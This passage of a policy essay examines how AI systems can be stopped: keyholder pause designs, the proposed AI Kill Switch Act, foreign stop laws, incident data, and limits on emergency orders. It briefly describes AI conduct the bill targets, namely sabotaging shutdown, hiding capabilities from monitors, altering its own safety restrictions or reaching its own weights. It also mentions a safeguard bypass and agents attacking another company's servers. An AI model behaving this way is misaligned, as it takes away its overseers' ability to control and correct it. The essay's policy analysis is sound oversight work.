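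The design is weakest against an abusive keyholder who needs only a short stop. An official could pause an electoral commission's agents on the night of the count, and 24 hours might be long enough to do the damage. The forum post *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?* warns that someone could time a pause to harm a particular party, and favours requiring two approvals. Requiring two approvals would suit electoral commissions, courts and hospitals. It would raise their risk of a blocked pause from 0.001% to 0.05%, which seems a small drawback.

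Keyholders might also try to turn short pauses into a permanent stop. OpenZeppelin found that a hijacked ZKsync council could have kept the network frozen by ordering one freeze after another, a flaw the developers have since fixed. To prevent this, the time limits in the table apply to the agent rather than to each keyholder. Otherwise, five allied keyholders could pause Atlas for five days by taking turns, without needing a second approval.

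Three allied keyholders could still revoke any agent. Protection against that depends on who appoints the keyholders and on courts that can overturn their orders. The design also covers only orders that go through the authority. A model provider could still halt Atlas by closing the firm's account, without asking any of the five keyholders.

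## Legal checks on the power to revoke

Technical checks can prevent one keyholder from halting a million agents, but they cannot restrain keyholders who agree with one another or a government that bypasses the checks. A law on stopping AI systems therefore has to specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, how widely and for how long. It must also specify who reviews the order and who decides when the system can restart.

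The commerce secretary published no evidence for the June 2026 order against Anthropic and set no end date. Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a government power to block dangerous models, but, as Rozenshtein notes, he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is the most detailed American attempt to write such a power into law.

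### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, measured at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through its cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions every year.

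Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to require each covered company to be able to stop its model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
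- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

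Events during red-teaming, which is structured adversarial testing, or during other structured testing do not count.

The homeland security secretary can order the company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When DHS writes its rules, it must also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving work to a backup system. This duty is weak because DHS could consider those measures and then leave them out of the rules.

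Some supporters describe the power as broader than it is. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said it would let the government act when a system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The text allows an order only after an incident has happened. However, concealment and loss of control can count as incidents before anyone is hurt, which narrows the gap between Carson's description and the text.

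Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, reports that DHS would have no direct access to developers' servers and that the company would carry out the order itself. This is a useful protection because an intruder at DHS could forge an order but could not halt the agents directly.

A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from one model might prefer to pay. DHS could then ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

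### What the bill leaves out

Lieu's office published a copy of the bill dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced. In that text, orders never expire, and nothing sets out when a stopped system may run again. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days, but the court has no deadline for ruling.

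Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That rule would give officials a reason to hurry, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let them get their way by doing nothing.

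Only the company can use the bill's appeal process. If an order stopped the model behind Atlas, the travel agent, the firm that depends on Atlas would be entitled to a notice where practicable, but not to reasons or a hearing. It would have to rely on its provider to appeal, and a provider that wants government contracts might not. The bill gives the firm no other way to challenge the order, though the firm could perhaps sue under general administrative law.

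The bill also would not require providers to secure the shutdown mechanism or DHS to authenticate its orders. Every large provider would have to maintain the means to cut off all its customers, which an attacker would want to control. CISA would have to publish standards for shutting systems down, and these might cover security, but they would be voluntary. Requiring signed orders and regular tests would be an easy improvement.

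The power over individual accounts also needs tighter limits. A provider must be able to suspend any account that DHS identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". DHS could not order a suspension without a covered incident, but every large provider would still have to build the ability to suspend a single customer, and a later government might use it for other purposes.

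### The June 2026 order under the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the problem with Anthropic's models, but the bill's text fits neither case well.

In June, Amazon's researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This bypass would probably not have been a covered incident under the bill. Nobody had reported deaths, $100 million in damage, resistance to a shutdown or concealment from a monitor, so DHS would have had to claim loss of control. The department could have argued that the model had written code for exploiting software flaws in a high-stakes setting, and that Anthropic never intended it to. But a model that does what a user asks is being misused, not pursuing a goal of its own. The researchers' work may also have counted as structured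 testing, which the bill excludes.

That is arguably the right result. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique of the June order, points out that every AI model will have vulnerabilities that need patching. If each one justified an emergency order, the government could stop any model at almost any time. However, if someone found a bypass that did enable mass attacks, the bill would make DHS wait for an attack before it could act.

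The bill is also unclear about whether its $500 million test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's large models together. If it applies to each model, the bill would miss new ones, whose flaws people are least likely to have found. Fable 5, for example, was three days old, so it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If the test applies to all the models together, Anthropic would presumably have been covered. DHS could settle this by rule, but Congress would do better to settle it in the text.

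Suppose DHS had claimed loss of control anyway and sent its order when Commerce did, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The secretary would have had to consult two other officials and determine that an incident had occurred, but would not have had to show Anthropic the evidence. Anthropic would have had until 5:21 pm on Sunday to ask for reconsideration, and the official who issued the order would have reviewed it. Depending on when Anthropic asked, the answer would have been due between Wednesday 17 June and Friday 19 June, at least 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic would have had until 11 August to go to court.

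The Hugging Face case is less clear-cut. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so it may have fallen outside the bill. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that the agents had left that environment when they attacked another company's servers.

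The bill does not limit the Commerce Department's export-control powers. Officials who could not show a covered incident could still send another letter like June's, with no expiry date and no five-day deadline for an answer. The bill's safeguards would therefore apply only when the government chose to act under the bill. To prevent this, Congress could make the new law the only basis for halting a model inside the United States, or apply the same safeguards to export orders that have that effect.

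### Supporters, critics and prospects

The bill requires companies to be able to stop their models and lets the government order a shutdown. The case for the requirement is strong. OpenAI took ten days to shut down all the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, and a company that had built and practised a shutdown would probably be faster. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says customers will trust agents with riskier work if developers can stop them. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though we can't infer from this how many would support the government's power to order one.

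The best argument for the power is that officials who are unsure of their authority may fail to act. During the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had enough information to issue an emergency order by June 2015, but did not issue one then, partly because officials wrongly believed they lacked the authority.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, is the bill's most prominent critic. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that the government is very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety, and warns that American law will burden American developers but not Chinese ones.

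Thierer is probably right that a government order would arrive too late for an attack that lasts minutes. But under the duty the company could still act on its own, and some emergencies last weeks. His point about competition is weaker against this bill than it would be against a licensing scheme, because the bill requires no approval before release. One example in the same article, America's slow growth in commercial drones, involves years of approvals and paperwork.

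Thierer's warning about abuse is harder to answer. He thinks a mandatory kill switch for any communications technology raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. *Reason* reports that Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010, and that its backers gave up partly because it could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. A power to suspend chosen accounts makes the concern about speech more serious. That concern is a reason to narrow the government's power, but it has little effect on the case for the companies' duty.

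As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office on 3 January; otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring developers to have a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

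The bill's chances may improve next year, when Democrats will control both chambers. House Democrats have also elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests Trump might reconsider on AI, because it is one of the few issues with support in both parties.

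### Stop powers in other countries

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, one of South Korea's two framework acts, and Vietnam's AI law. The other four, from California, China and South Korea, apply to a service or its use. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

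The count is a good guide to AI-specific law, but it doesn't reliably show what governments can do. Perez left out general laws, such as vehicle codes, and did not try to cover every country. The United States, for example, stopped two models even though it had no AI-specific power to halt a running system in June 2026.

| Law | Who can order a stop | When | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
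| EU AI Act | National authorities; for general-purpose models, the European Commission | When a system breaks the rules or presents a risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Korea, informatization act | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown |
| Korea, AI act | The science and ICT minister | After finding a breach of safety duties | An end to the breach |
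| Vietnam, AI law | The responsible state agencies | After a serious incident, when necessary | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The US homeland security secretary | After a covered incident | Proportionate action, up to shutdown |

In the EU, the power to halt a running system lies mainly with private parties. The deployer of a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority can operate the built-in stop function. An authority can order a recall, which under the AI Act includes "disabling the use" of a system, so authorities may be able to halt running systems even though the Act focuses on markets. But an authority can give the operator up to 15 working days to comply, which is too long if an agent is emptying bank accounts. A company that ignores the Commission's order about a general-purpose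 model risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Korea's informatization act grants the most direct shutdown power and sets the fewest limits on who holds it. Any agency head can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no particular institution is responsible for ordering the shutdown. Several agencies might each wait for another to act, or give conflicting orders. The good-cause exception protects companies against mistaken orders, but they could also use it to delay justified ones. Korea's newer AI act only lets a minister order an end to a violation after an investigation.

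Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibility the most complete of any national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. This is a sensible way to address missed stops, but it does much less about wrongful ones because "when necessary" leaves the agency a great deal of discretion.

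### What was missing when nobody stopped a system

Perez's study of AI harms reported in the public AI Incident Database helps show where new legal powers would matter. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded the incidents without access to the other's answers, and Perez excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

The system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents. Private organisations decided to stop it in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34, and a built-in technical cutoff worked in only 32.

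Perez judged that 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop had a means of stopping the system that nobody used, and that the other 632 could have had one but did not. Of those 632, 506 lacked the legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, was a typical example of missing legal authority. Critics documented its flaws for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

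Law was the missing element in only 14% of such cases involving agents, compared with 87% of those involving non-agentic systems. The figure for agents is based on just 35 incidents, mostly involving vehicles or robots. A legal power to stop an agent is of little use if nobody has built a way to stop it, so the bill's duty to maintain a shutdown capability may matter more than its emergency power.

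The split between law and technology is the least certain part of the study. The two models agreed on how a system had been stopped in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. Some of the 506 also involve deepfakes and similar content, which the rules classed as legal gaps even though reliable automatic screening does not exist.

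Perez proposes a duty to maintain a stop capability at every site and a public emergency power over infrastructure. Because some stops will fail, Perez also calls for backup channels and for plans to contain and repair the damage. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. This right would make both wrongful and missed stops less likely, provided that the company can see the same evidence.

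### Orders that expire

American environmental law offers a tested model for limiting emergency orders. Under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA can act against pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". It must normally ask a court to stop the polluter, but if a lawsuit would be too slow, it can issue an order itself. The order takes effect at once and lapses after 60 days unless the agency sues. If it sues in time, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

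The agency therefore has to justify continuing the order, rather than the polluter having to sue to end it. The short automatic extension prevents a dangerous factory from restarting just because a judge needs another week.

The right time limit for such orders is hard to choose. From 1977 to 1990, these orders lasted only 24 hours unless the EPA sued. If it did, they lasted 48 hours, or longer if the court allowed. Congress evidently came to think this was too short and extended the limit. Adashek's *Part 1*, a history of the provision, reports that the EPA has not used the power often even with the longer limit. This might be because officials are careful or because they find the power awkward to use.

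Sixty days would be too long for most AI models. The June order lasted 18 days, so a 60-day limit would not have affected it. With a seven-day limit, Commerce would have had to renew the order by 19 June and again by 26 June to keep it in force. Each renewal should require new evidence, such as tests carried out since the last order, and not just Amazon's original report again.

Another provision of the U.S. Code, on emergencies affecting power plants, limits a president's order to 90 days or the length of the emergency, whichever is shorter. The president must send any extension to Congress, which can review it.

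In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a short time. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the powers for two months, and each further two months would need a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%. At the 80% stage, 88 members of the 435-member House of Representatives could block an extension. A governing party with 55% of the seats could extend the powers only once without votes from its opponents.

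This would suit a power to halt many companies' agents at once, because using that power could disrupt a whole country and a government might be tempted to keep it. It would suit an order against a single model less well, because legislators are poor judges of whether a software patch works. A minority could also force a halt to end while the agents were still dangerous. If the danger lasted, Congress could pass an ordinary law after a full debate instead of extending the emergency.

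### Review before a stop and review after it

Courts can review a stop afterwards without delaying it, because the agents have already halted by the time the hearing begins. Defenders of broad stop powers often object that courts are too slow, which is a good argument against requiring a judge's approval before every stop, but not against later review.

American law already uses both approaches, requiring a court order before some actions and letting officials take others first. A federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger in a workplace cannot close it, and the labor secretary must ask a court to do so. The Clean Air Act lets officials act first when a lawsuit would take too long. A law on AI agents could also combine the two. If thieves were using Atlas, an official could order the provider to suspend it immediately and explain the order to a judge within two days. An official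 who wanted to keep a model from all its customers for a month would need the judge's approval within the first week.

Court review of a shutdown order is of little use unless it is quick. The federal appeals court in Washington, which would hear cases under the AI Kill Switch Act, took until September to rule on the Pentagon's March designation of Anthropic. Most companies that depended on a halted model would have replaced it or failed well before then. Congress could require a first ruling on whether an order should stay in force within, for example, seven days, and allow longer for the full case.

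A ruling against a shutdown order must also prevent the government from reissuing the order in another form. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a court blocked the government's ban on deepwater drilling, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued a new one with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the earlier ruling covered only the original ban. A stop law should therefore forbid the government from replacing a blocked order with one that relies on the same evidence.

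### Reasons, restarting and compensation

A company can't fix the problem or contest the order unless it knows why it has to stop a model. It should get written reasons with the order, or within a day if there is no time to write them first. Officials could give it sensitive details in confidence and publish a summary for everyone else. The Clean Air Act requires officials to "attempt to confirm" that their information is accurate before they act. A quick check like this would catch some false evidence without delaying an urgent order.

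The order should also state what would end it. Perez points to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators lifted in November 2020 after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed "before further flight". They had not set a return date or made the return depend on finishing the accident investigation. An order against an AI model could similarly end once an independent tester confirmed that a new safeguard blocked the reported attack. Stating such a condition would make it harder for officials to demand unrelated concessions. It works best alongside an expiry date, because officials could otherwise set a condition the company could never meet.

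Compensation is the hardest of these safeguards to design. Suppose an order halts Atlas for 18 days and costs a travel company $20,000 a day. A court later finds that the evidence justified only the first five days. The company lost $260,000 over the other 13, and its contract probably prevents it from recovering the money from the model provider. If 10,000 companies each lost the same amount, the government would owe them $2.6 billion.

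Compensation that large would discourage overreach, but it could also make officials hesitate in a real emergency. The law could limit this by requiring compensation only for orders that were unreasonable on the evidence available at the time, or that lasted after the evidence had changed. The government would then owe nothing for honest mistakes in the first few days. The money should come from public funds, so that officials facing a possible catastrophe don't have to worry about being ruined financially. A provider whose own negligence led to the order should get nothing, but its customers should still be able to claim.
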